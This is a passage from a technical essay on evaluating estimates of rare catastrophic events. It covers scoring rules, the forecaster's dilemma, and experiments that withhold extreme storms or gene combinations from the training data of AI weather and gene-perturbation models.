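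The logarithmic score penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, although people often describe it as harsh on underestimates. The exception is an estimate of zero, which gets an infinite loss if the event can happen. In the table, an estimate ten times too high gets almost five times the loss of one ten times too low, and the same loss as one about 2,200 times too low. The logarithmic score alone is therefore a poor guide if missed dangers are the main worry.

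The implementation of a score can also erase the differences that matter. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one language model to forecast news events, using a different proper score as the reward for each. The copy trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated, while the one trained on the Brier score was best at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. To keep the calculations stable, the researchers raised any forecast below 0.001 to 0.001. This did little harm on news questions, where 27% of the training events happened. In the plant, forecasts of 0.0001, 0.00001 and one in a billion would all get the same score, so training would not teach an estimator to tell them apart.

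### Comparing the logarithms directly

All these scores exist because forecasters normally see only outcomes. The tester of a synthetic world has the right probability, and can simply take the ratio of the two numbers:

error = log₁₀(estimate / right answer).

An estimate ten times too low has an error of −1, and one a hundred times too high has an error of +2. The size of an error means the same thing whether the right answer is one in a hundred or one in a million. A single estimate is enough to reveal a tenfold error, even if the catastrophe never happens.

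Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make this kind of comparison for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured how often small language models ranked a given token as most likely, using about 4.3 billion random inputs for each kind of text. They then tested estimation methods that could run the model only 65,536 times. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, explains that they could run billions of inputs because the models were so small. An event with a probability of one in a billion would still occur only about four times, so its measured frequency could easily be off by half. The plant's correct answers are calculated by multiplying settings, so they have no sampling error.

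Wu and Hilton note that the mean squared logarithmic error isn't a proper score. This matters when the tester compares estimates with the true probabilities of many worlds. Suppose two kinds of plant are equally common and look the same in the records, but have true probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.000001. The best available probability is their average, about 0.00005, but the answer with the lowest mean squared logarithmic error is 0.00001, which is five times too low. The error also can't be computed for plants where the event can't happen, because zero has no logarithm. The tester should average over the worlds first, to get the best available probability, and take logarithms afterwards.

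Estimates of exactly zero cause the same trouble. Wu and Hilton dealt with them by fitting a correction to each method's outputs, but choosing the correction required the right answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those answers in real use. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more heavily it penalizes an underestimate than an equally large overestimate.

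When they changed that setting, the ranking of the methods changed. Their own method, which had less bias, generally did better when the two kinds of error were penalized about equally. An older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Someone building a guardrail might well prefer the older method, while someone who wants fewer false alarms might prefer theirs. The tester should therefore choose the penalties before seeing the results, and publish the signed errors so that others can apply different penalties. The tester should also count estimates of zero separately, because ruling out a catastrophe is a different kind of mistake from slightly underestimating its probability.

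### Why the catastrophes alone can't be scored

Testing estimators only on cases in which the catastrophe happened, and checking which of them gave it the highest probability, rewards exaggeration. People do something similar after a disaster when they ask who saw it coming.

Suppose one estimator for the pump chain gives the correct probability, 0.0001, and a second always gives 0.01. In a year when the vessel bursts, their logarithmic losses are 9.2 and 4.6, so the second scores much better, although it overestimates the risk. An estimator that gave a burst a probability of 99% every year would score better still in that year, with a loss of 0.01. Over all years, the second estimator has an expected loss of about 0.0105, ten times that of the correct one.

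Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call this the "forecaster's dilemma" in a paper of that name. In one simulation, they compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" who made the same forecasts but added 2.5 to each. Over all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist had 6.96. On the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. They also mention the scientists whom an Italian court convicted of manslaughter after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

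The selection also makes a perfect forecast look too low. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, October 2026), a study of AI forecasts of record-breaking weather, proves this. Suppose a day's temperature follows a bell curve around 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the forecaster correctly gives 41 °C as the average. If we keep only the days that went above 42 °C, their average is about 42.5 °C, and the forecast looks 1.5 °C too cold. If we keep only those above 43 °C, it looks 2.4 °C too cold. The forecast was right, but we discarded the cooler days that it also had to cover. An error that grows with the severity of the event is therefore not enough to show that a model can't extrapolate.

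A tester can make the same mistake in a synthetic world, even with exact probabilities, by leaving out the plants with no such step. The fifth condition is meant to prevent this.

### Threshold-weighted scores

Testers may still want a score that concentrates on extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues use one that leaves out the ordinary part of the scale but keeps all the cases. It needs a forecast of a quantity, such as temperature or peak pressure, in the form of a full probability distribution. For an outcome x, the score is

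∫ (F(z) − 1[x ≤ z])² dz, from the threshold u upwards,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at or below z, and 1[x ≤ z] is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. With no threshold, this is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier losses at every possible cut-off.

With a record of 40 °C as the threshold, the bell-curve forecast around 41 °C and an exaggerated one around 44 °C would score as follows:

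| Forecast | Day reaches 43 °C | Day reaches 38 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 41 °C | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Centred on 44 °C | 0.60 | 3.44 |

The exaggerated forecast scores better on the record-breaking day, but its false alarm incurs a large penalty on the ordinary day. The threshold has to be fixed before the outcome is known, since giving a case extra weight because it turned out to be extreme would again favor exaggerated forecasts.

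Lerch and colleagues found that scores of this type restored the right ranking in their simulation, giving the perfect forecaster 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. But with limited data, such scores didn't generally make it easier to tell good forecasts from bad ones. When one of two competing forecasts was exactly right, the ordinary logarithmic score usually did at least as well.

In the plant, the estimator could forecast the peak pressure in the vessel, with the threshold set at the pressure where vessels burst. This tests its forecast of how severe an accident would be as well as how likely. A yes-or-no question can miss errors about severity. Merrill and colleagues found that in a simulated strategy game, more capable models had better Brier scores on long-range yes-or-no questions but worse scores on full distributions, because the upper ends of their forecasts followed growth that later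 broke down. Scoring yes-or-no answers derived from the same distributions also favored the more capable models.

A threshold-weighted score is less useful for judging the probability of the burst itself. Like the Brier score, it squares differences between probabilities, so a tenfold error in a tiny probability barely changes the score. Comparing the logarithms of the probabilities directly works better.

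Van Velthoven and colleagues also split each average score into the part from cases that passed the threshold and the part from cases that didn't, because a system can improve its score mainly by raising fewer false alarms. A tester can split the scores for the plants in the last two conditions the same way.

### How many worlds the test needs

If the tester scores outcomes, rare events require a very large number of worlds. Suppose an estimator states a probability of 1% for each of 1,000 worlds. If it is right, about 10 worlds will have the catastrophe, give or take 3 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). Chance could easily produce 7 or 13, so the test could detect a tenfold error but not a 30% error.

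If bursts occurred at the pump chain's probability, 1,000 plant-years would most likely contain none. The tester would need about 108,000 plant-years, with about 11 bursts, for the expected difference in logarithmic score between forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.00001 to reach twice its typical random error.

Smaller forecast errors take more events to detect. Serafini and colleagues compare a forecast probability of 0.001 with one a third as large, across 10,000 places where an earthquake might occur. A tester can prefer the higher forecast with 95% confidence only after more than 12 earthquakes. If that forecast is correct, about 10 will occur, so the tester has only about a one in five chance of identifying it as the better one.

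Comparing estimates directly with the right probability avoids this drawback, but the designer should still vary the step probabilities from world to world and include the best constant answer as a baseline, as Wu and Hilton do. If an estimator's errors typically vary by a factor of three between worlds, 100 worlds are enough to measure its average bias to within about 12%.

In a new-step holdout, the number of dangerous worlds also varies by chance. If the designer gives each world a 1% chance of containing the hidden step, one batch of 1,000 might have 7 such worlds and another 13. The tester should either calculate the best available probability from that 1%, not from the share in the batch, or put the step in exactly 10 worlds chosen at random.

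These figures assume that the worlds are independent. In the weather study, only 28 observations passed the most extreme heat threshold, and neighbouring ones may have belonged to the same heatwave. Synthetic worlds can have the same problem if the designer makes them by slightly altering a few originals. A thousand plants copied from ten designs may provide little more evidence than the ten designs.

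## Weather models tested on storms removed from their training data

The existing tests most similar to these holdouts come from weather forecasting. AI models trained on past weather now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts on most standard scores. Because the worst storms are rare, a model may have to forecast one stronger than any it was trained on. A few researchers have tested whether models can do this by removing storms from the training data.

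Unlike in a synthetic world, nobody knows the true probability of a given storm in the real atmosphere, so the tests start a model from the weather on a particular day and compare its forecast for the next few days with what happened. They show whether a model can forecast a storm that reaches a strength or place missing from its training data, but not whether it can estimate how often such storms occur.

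### Removing the strong cyclones

The most controlled experiment is by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, a model that takes a snapshot of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Repeating this step gives a forecast for several days. They trained the model on data from 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and tested it on storms from 2018 to 2023.

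The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to Categories 3 to 5 on the hurricane scale, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5, the highest. The researchers prepared five training sets:

- **Full:** all the data.
- **No strong cyclones:** no snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data.
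- **Random removal:** the same amount of data and the same mix of seasons, but with all the strong cyclones left in.
- **No strong Pacific cyclones:** the 988 hPa rule applied only to the tropical western Pacific.
- **No strong Atlantic cyclones:** the same rule applied only to the tropical North Atlantic.

The researchers trained 25 FourCastNet models, five on each set, with different random starting weights. Each model took about a week to train on four graphics processors. The researchers tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms, using 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

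The forecasts for Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, show the typical result. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random-removal models predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening again, and none had its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days. These models predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was wrong.

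The same thing happened across all 20 storms. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones followed the strengthening for about a day and then predicted almost no more. When a forecast began a day after that point, they predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

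The random-removal models did about as well as the full ones, so having less data was not the problem. Nor would ordinary testing have revealed it. The models without strong cyclones were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. (A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.)

The models seem to have failed more because their training data lacked examples of such storms than because their forecasts broke the physics of a cyclone. In a real cyclone, the pressure gradient and the wind speed are closely balanced. Sun and colleagues found that forecasts from both these models and the full models broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, yet the full models predicted the storms' strength fairly well.

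*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment of this kind in a fully synthetic system. In 2019, Scher and Messori trained a neural network on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. The network reproduced the motion almost perfectly when its training data covered all of it. When they removed part of the motion from the training data, the network did very poorly on that part, even though the same three equations govern all of it.

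### Did the removal create a false limit?

The way the researchers removed the storms may explain some of the failure. The last stage of FourCastNet's training uses each snapshot to predict the next two, so the researchers had to remove the two snapshots before each strong cyclone as well as those containing it.

Suppose two storms both have a central pressure of 992 hPa. One falls to 985 hPa within 12 hours, so its snapshot at 992 hPa is removed from the training data. The other weakens, so its snapshot stays. In the remaining data, no tropical storm ever crosses 988 hPa, and a model could reasonably infer that none can. Removing the first storm's snapshot is the same mistake as deleting the pump failures that ended in a burst.

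So the experiment does not fully settle whether the models were unable to extrapolate from weaker storms or had learned a limit that the removal introduced into the data. As in the repair for the pump chain, the training error could exclude each storm from the moment it first passes a set pressure, whether it then strengthens or weakens. That would remove the false evidence of a limit, though the model would still have to extrapolate beyond that pressure.

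### Learning from storms elsewhere

The models that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better. They predicted that every test storm in that ocean would strengthen, and predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full models. The removal created a false limit in that ocean too, but strong cyclones elsewhere in the training data were apparently enough to outweigh it.

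Sun and colleagues found this surprising because FourCastNet's inputs contain indirect information about location, so it could have learned separate rules for each ocean. Its forecasts were still generally worse than the full models', perhaps because it had fewer strong cyclones to learn from. Western Pacific storms accounted for about 51% of the snapshots removed in the global version, and Atlantic storms for about 9%.

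The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many middle-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Middle-latitude storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water vapour. Winds in the tropics also become much stronger as the pressure falls, whereas very low pressure in the middle latitudes often comes with light winds.

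A check on pressure alone, over the whole globe, would have shown that the test values were within the training range. Anyone who designs a holdout therefore has to look at all the inputs to a mechanism together, as with hot vessels and thin walls, and here also at whether the same mechanism produced them.

### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

Some real events allow a similar test without removing any training data. In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai and caused about $3 billion in insured losses. In ERA5, the rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest figure for that square in the training data of two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, was 33 mm.

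*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined the two models' forecasts. GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and still about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi forecast 44 mm one day ahead but only about 25 mm five days ahead.

A model could get beyond the local record in two ways. It could extrapolate, which means learning from weaker storms in the same place. Or it could learn from equally strong storms with similar dynamics in other places, which the researchers call translocation. They conclude that GraphCast succeeded through translocation, for three reasons:

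1. The training data contained many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain. The northward flow of moisture was unprecedented for Dubai but not for the hemisphere.
2. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai responded to small changes in the weather over a huge area, from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, even when forecasting only six hours ahead.
3. GraphCast did badly on five of the heaviest storms of this type in 2020–2023. They brought about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, but its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm.

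The first reason shows only that GraphCast had something to learn from. The second is weaker than it looks because it concerns how the forecast for Dubai depends on distant weather on the same day, whereas translocation means learning from storms in other places on other days. A model that used only nearby weather, but applied the same rule everywhere, could learn from a storm in Florida and apply what it learned to Dubai.

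The third reason does not rule out extrapolation either. The training data included a storm of this type with 126 mm of rain, so GraphCast underestimated rainfall within its training range. This suggests that it generally smooths out sharp peaks, which could hide any ability to extrapolate. FuXi's results also suggest smoothing, since its forecast exceeded the local record of 33 mm one day ahead but not five days ahead, with the same training data. Sun and colleagues accept that some extrapolation remains possible.

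Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms from other regions would show whether it needed them to forecast the Dubai rainfall. The Dubai study makes this point but did not retrain any model, because that would have taken too much computing. The cyclone experiment is better evidence that translocation happens at all, though it used a different model and a different kind of storm.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

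Results from single storms can be misleading, so other researchers have looked at many local records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a point on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, treating neighbouring points as separate.

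Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the main high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all of that year's weather, the AI models generally did better. On record-breaking weather, HRES did better at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. They concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

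Two studies from October 2026 reached nearly the opposite conclusion for heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer AI models, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier loss on whether a heat record would be broken was 24% lower than the ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% lower. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI systems with the same ensemble and found that all four did better on heat and cold records at the tested lead times of two to ten days. Their results for wind were mixed.

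Three differences explain much of the disagreement.

The models in Zhang's comparison each give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 42 °C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38 °C or 44 °C. The average is 41 °C, so a model that predicts it perfectly would not forecast a record, although the chance of one is 50%. HRES is a single physical simulation, so it would forecast a temperature close to either 38 °C or 44 °C. The newer AI models produce many possible outcomes, about half of which would be above the record in this example.

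*Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) provides other evidence that averaging affects forecasts of extremes. It tested six single-forecast AI models 10 to 15 days ahead. They generally caught fewer heat extremes than the European Centre's model, largely because their maps were too smooth.

Zhang's main result covers only records that happened, a selection that makes even perfect forecasts look too low. The October studies mainly used scores that count every day. Zhang and colleagues knew about the problem and also compared the cases in which both HRES and an AI model had forecast a record. HRES still did better, so selection alone doesn't explain their result.

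These comparisons mainly scored forecasts against reconstructions of the weather, not thermometer readings. ERA5 is one such reconstruction, and the starting state of each HRES forecast is another. Zhang's group followed standard practice by scoring most AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting states. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison, scoring every model against the same reference. In two-day-ahead forecasts of record temperatures in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when all were scored against its starting states. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference.

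The two reconstructions often disagree about whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES starting states, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI models had a clear advantage when tested against the HRES data, but an inconsistent one against ERA5. They also did better when tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2's Brier loss was 10% lower at 72 hours and 19% lower at 84 hours.

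### How much the new heat results show

The October studies are good evidence that AI systems can give useful probabilities for local heat records. They are weaker evidence of extrapolation.

One problem is that the physics-based ensemble is not a very demanding opponent. In Wessel's study, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every one of its forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. But a standard statistical correction for the ensemble's usual errors cut its figure to between 9% and 16%. (The AI models still had better Brier scores than the corrected ensemble.)

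Some of the advantage also comes from cases in which no record fell. In the comparison by Van Velthoven and colleagues, these cases accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in forecasting heat records two days ahead. The physics-based ensemble predicted about eight times as many of the most extreme heat records as occurred in ERA5, so a system could beat it on those records mainly by giving fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms are useful in a warning system, but giving fewer of them is different from recognising a real record in advance.

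Wessel's group defined a record as anything above the 1979–2017 maximum, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021. Some of the "records" may therefore have been no hotter than an earlier day in the same place in the model's training data.

A local record may be ordinary somewhere else. A temperature that has never occurred in London in July is common in Madrid, and a global model is trained on data from both. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they point to experiments that remove extreme events from the training data as a way to test for such limits.

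Probabilistic models can still underestimate the strongest cyclone winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested three such models on 178 tropical cyclones, without removing any storms from the training data. FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, located the 2025 storms better than the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of the 41 cases that could be scored. But FGN and GenCast both tended to make the strongest winds too weak, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. ERA5 may be part of the cause, because it also underestimates cyclone winds, and the models' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on the HRES data.

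Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 papers and concluded that the peer-reviewed evidence still favours physics-based models for record-breaking weather. Only a handful of the papers dealt with records, and almost all of those tested models that produce a single forecast. The review also left out preprints. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with the October results on heat.

### StormGen and Hurricane Harvey

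StormGen generates rainstorms instead of forecasting the weather. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues developed the model from ten years of hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, 2026). Given the first hours of a storm, StormGen produces many possible versions of the rest.

StormGen's training data excluded the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey's. The model then generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. This share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

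For Harvey, StormGen received a single hour of rainfall and generated 64 continuations. Over two watersheds north of downtown Houston, the median was 268 mm in the next 24 hours, and a tenth of the continuations exceeded about 460 mm. StormGen easily went beyond its training data, but it produced too much rain compared with the reference figure of 168 mm.

StormGen's apparent success is not directly comparable with FourCastNet's failure because the two models had different tasks. StormGen received the opening rainfall and a setting that instructed it to produce an extreme storm. The researchers defined that setting from the training data, and it did not reveal the withheld storm's duration or intensity. But it did give away whether the storm would become extreme, which is the most important thing to predict in a warning. FourCastNet had to predict that from the state of the atmosphere.

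A useful control would be to give StormGen the first hours of ordinary storms with the same "extreme" setting. If the continuations were just as severe, the severity would come mostly from the setting, whereas much milder continuations would mean that StormGen was using information from the opening rainfall.

The conditioning also means that StormGen's output applies only to storms already assumed to be extreme. If 40% of its continuations flood a neighbourhood, that figure estimates the chance of flooding given such a storm. A yearly probability also depends on how often such storms occur. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that the frequencies need calibration before anyone uses them this way.

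Some of the paper's other results need caution. Its comparison with a short-range rainfall model uses constructed examples, and a test of whether StormGen fills gaps in flood records uses altered historical storms instead of StormGen's output. The test on the 96 withheld windows has neither problem.

### Which of the four cases each test represents

| Test | What the training data lacked | Case |
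|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet without strong cyclones anywhere | Tropical pressures below 988 hPa | Known step beyond its observed range |
| FourCastNet without strong cyclones in one ocean | Strong cyclones in that ocean | Known step in a new place |
| Dubai's 2024 rainfall | More than 33 mm in 12 hours around Dubai | Probably a known step in a new place |
| Local heat, cold and wind records | Values beyond the local monthly record | New place if similar weather occurred elsewhere, otherwise beyond the observed range |
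| StormGen without 96 storm windows | The most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall | Mostly beyond the observed range, perhaps with some new combinations of familiar values |

None of these tests is a clean example of either a known-step holdout, like the pump chain, or a new-step holdout. In weak cyclones, warm water already evaporates, the vapour condenses and the released heat drives the winds. Removing strong cyclones from the training data therefore removes the most intense examples of these processes, but no physical law.

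Listing a storm's strengthening from Category 3 to Category 5 as a single step would not change this, because FourCastNet's six-hourly data on winds, pressures, temperatures and humidity include the same smaller steps in weaker storms. To withhold a physical law, a designer would probably need a simulated atmosphere. For example, they could train a model on a simulation in which water vapour never condenses and test it on one in which it does.

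There is better evidence that weather models can predict storms in new places than storms stronger than any in their training data. When FourCastNet's training data lacked strong cyclones in one ocean, it could partly apply what it had learned from equally strong cyclones in another. Strong storms with a different mechanism did not help. An estimator might therefore predict a first event in one place from events elsewhere, if they share its mechanism and are strong enough.

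FourCastNet is the only forecasting model that has been trained without the strongest real storms and then tested directly on them, and it failed. That result covers one model and one kind of storm, and the false limit may have contributed to the failure. None of these studies retrained a newer probabilistic model without its strongest storms, so the heat results can't show whether such a model would do better.

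Sun and colleagues also suggest a test that would come closer to measuring the probability of a catastrophe. A physics-based climate model can simulate hundreds of years of weather or more. Researchers could train an AI model on a short stretch of that simulation, have it generate a much longer one, and compare how often the worst storms occur there and in the climate model's own long run. The climate model would be the synthetic world, and its long run would provide the correct storm frequency.

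## Experiments that withhold combinations and components separately

None of the weather experiments removed a physical process from the training data. Gene research comes closer to running both designs side by side, because one dataset can supply both new combinations of familiar genes and genes absent from training.

### Switching genes on and off

The experiments use CRISPR, a tool that makes a chosen gene in a cell more or less active, depending on the version. Researchers treat thousands of cells this way and then read each cell's RNA, which shows how active all of its genes are. Reading the RNA destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after treatment. Researchers instead subtract the average gene activity of untreated cells from that of treated cells. The models must predict this average change for a treatment that is missing from their training data.

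Most tests on pairs use the Norman dataset, from 2019, in which researchers activated 105 single genes and 131 pairs of genes in human leukaemia cells. Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2023), in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, sorted test pairs by how many of the two genes training had shown on their own. Together with tests on single genes, this gives four kinds of test:

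| Test | What training shows | Closest design |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, both genes seen | Each gene alone, but not this pair | Known-step holdout |
| Pair, one gene unseen | One of the two genes | New-step holdout |
| Pair, neither gene seen | Other genes only | New-step holdout |
| Single unseen gene | Other genes only | New-step holdout |

The match is loose, because the two genes in a pair act at the same time and not one after the other.

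For a pair whose genes were each seen alone, the simplest prediction adds the two measured changes:

predicted level for the pair = level with A + level with B − level in untreated cells.

The levels are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying. If activating gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and activating gene B triples it, the predicted effect of activating both is a sixfold increase. This sum corresponds to the product of step rates in the plant, and any departure from it is an interaction. Biologists call an interaction synergistic if the combined change is larger than the sum, and buffering if it is smaller but in the same direction.

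### Seven deep models against a sum

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on the Norman data. Five were foundation models, already trained on large collections of cells. The researchers trained each model on 100 single genes and 62 pairs, tested it on another 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. They measured the distance between the predicted and observed activity of the 1,000 most active genes. All seven had substantially larger errors than the sum of the two single-gene effects, which doesn't use the training pairs.

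The researchers also tested whether the models could predict interactions. The 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes gave 124,000 possible interactions, of which the researchers found 5,035, or about 4%. They then checked where each model's predictions differed from the sum. No model predicted interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

Wherever the sum predicts a large change, the "no change" baseline amounts to predicting strong buffering, which was almost four times as common as synergy. This makes the baseline better than it sounds, but it can never find a synergistic interaction. The deep models also rarely predicted synergy, and they were seldom right when they did. Missing synergy is the more worrying failure for catastrophe prediction, because the pump that also runs the emergency cooling is a case of synergy.

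For single unseen genes, no deep model consistently predicted the response better than the average response to all the genes in training. A linear model consistently did better than every other method, but it represented each gene by its measured effects in a different type of cell, so the genes were known causes in a new setting.

### What has changed in 2026

A newer model predicts more accurately than the sum. Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, trained a fairly simple neural network on the single genes in the Norman data. They used 20 pairs only to choose which version of the trained network to keep, then tested that version on 111 other pairs. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.853, compared with 0.833 for the sum, and the average error was 16% lower.

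To predict the effect of activating genes A and B together, OCCAM first predicts the cell's state after activating A, then uses that state as the starting point for predicting the effect of activating B. It repeats this in the opposite order and averages the two results. The predicted effect of the second gene can therefore depend on how the first changed the cell, which a sum of the two genes' separate effects can't represent. OCCAM also receives outside information about each gene, including text descriptions and protein sequences.

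Bendidi and colleagues separately examined the 36 pairs that fitted the sum worst, after balancing for the size of the response. OCCAM's gain in correlation was 0.026 on these pairs and 0.013 on the 36 that fitted best. One would expect this difference if OCCAM had learned something about interactions. But a pair can also fit badly because of noise in the single-gene measurements, which affects the sum's predictions more than those of a model that smooths it out. The sum's predictions also remained the best at identifying the correct pair among the alternatives.

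*Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, October 2026) reached a more negative conclusion but did not test OCCAM. It compared eight methods, including the sum, on two sets of gene pairs, and no neural network consistently beat the sum. GEARS, a model from 2023, did worse than the sum in all 75 evaluations on the Norman data. For the pair CEBPE and CEBPA, the error was 0.036 for the sum and 0.096 for GEARS.

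Gao also measured how far each prediction departed from the sum. For GEARS, the rank correlation between this distance and the prediction's error was 0.98, so the larger the interaction it predicted, the larger its error tended to be. Part of this is arithmetic, because when the sum is nearly right, a prediction far from the sum must also be far from the truth. The distance is still a useful warning because anyone can calculate it before running the experiment. It worked much less well when the score covered only the 20 genes that mattered most for each pair.

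Ridge regression, a simple linear method, had an average error 17% lower than the sum's on the Norman data, about the same improvement as OCCAM's on a different split. So a method can lower the average error without identifying which genes interact. Most interactions are buffering, so making every predicted change slightly smaller could be enough to reduce the error. Shrinking all the changes equally would not raise a correlation, so OCCAM must be doing something more, but its scores don't show how much of that comes from predicting particular interactions. On the 20 genes, ridge regression did worse than the sum.

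### How a good average hides missed interactions

The 4% figure helps explain how a method can score well without predicting any interactions. Suppose 24 of 25 chains in the plant have no interaction and one has the eightfold interaction from the shared emergency cooling. An estimator that always multiplies the separate rates is exactly right on the 24 and wrong by a factor of eight on the other. Its average error, calculated on a logarithmic scale, is only about 9%.

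*BEND 2.0* (2026) measures this effect directly in AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of DNA mutations. The same mutation can have different effects on two genetic backgrounds, and AlphaGenome predicted these differences with a correlation of 0.26. When the researchers removed the predicted differences by averaging the model's two predictions for each mutation, the overall correlation changed by only 0.007. The overall score is therefore a poor test of whether the model predicts interactions between mutations and genetic backgrounds.

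Interactions may still be large, however. Gao estimates that they make up 68% of the total effect of a pair in the Norman data. This is compatible with the 4%, which includes only departures large enough to stand out statistically, because Gao's figure adds up departures across all the genes, probably including some measurement noise.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VCBench*, found a similar problem with nine models. Even when training had included both genes of a pair, every model's list of the 50 most affected genes overlapped with the measured list by less than a fifth on average. In another test on cells from new donors, all nine models had correlations above 0.9, but the overlap was only about 0.35.

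In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can fit the data well while losing the small part that differs between treatments, because most of what single-cell perturbation experiments measure is background activity that the treatment doesn't affect. They found that the internal representations of three foundation models were less useful than a standard statistical summary of the raw data for identifying which gene researchers had perturbed.

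### Pairs with unseen genes

Mao and colleagues also compared pairs according to how many of their genes had appeared in training, either alone or in another pair. They looked at the strongest responses, the top 1% of significantly affected genes, and counted how often the models predicted an increase where there was a decrease, or the reverse. The models got the direction wrong about 23% of the time when training had included both genes, 29% when it had included one, and 36% when it had included neither. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the models still knew something about pairs of unseen genes. (The three groups contain different pairs, so some of the difference may come from the pairs themselves.)

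Two other studies from 2026 ran both designs with the same methods. Ruan, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Genes*, introduced a model called scBIG and compared it with 13 earlier ones. Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi (2026), in *DRIFT*, used the same splits for a newer model. These are the correlations between predicted and measured changes:

| Model | New pairs of seen genes (Norman) | Withheld single genes (Norman) | Unseen single genes (RPE1 cells) |
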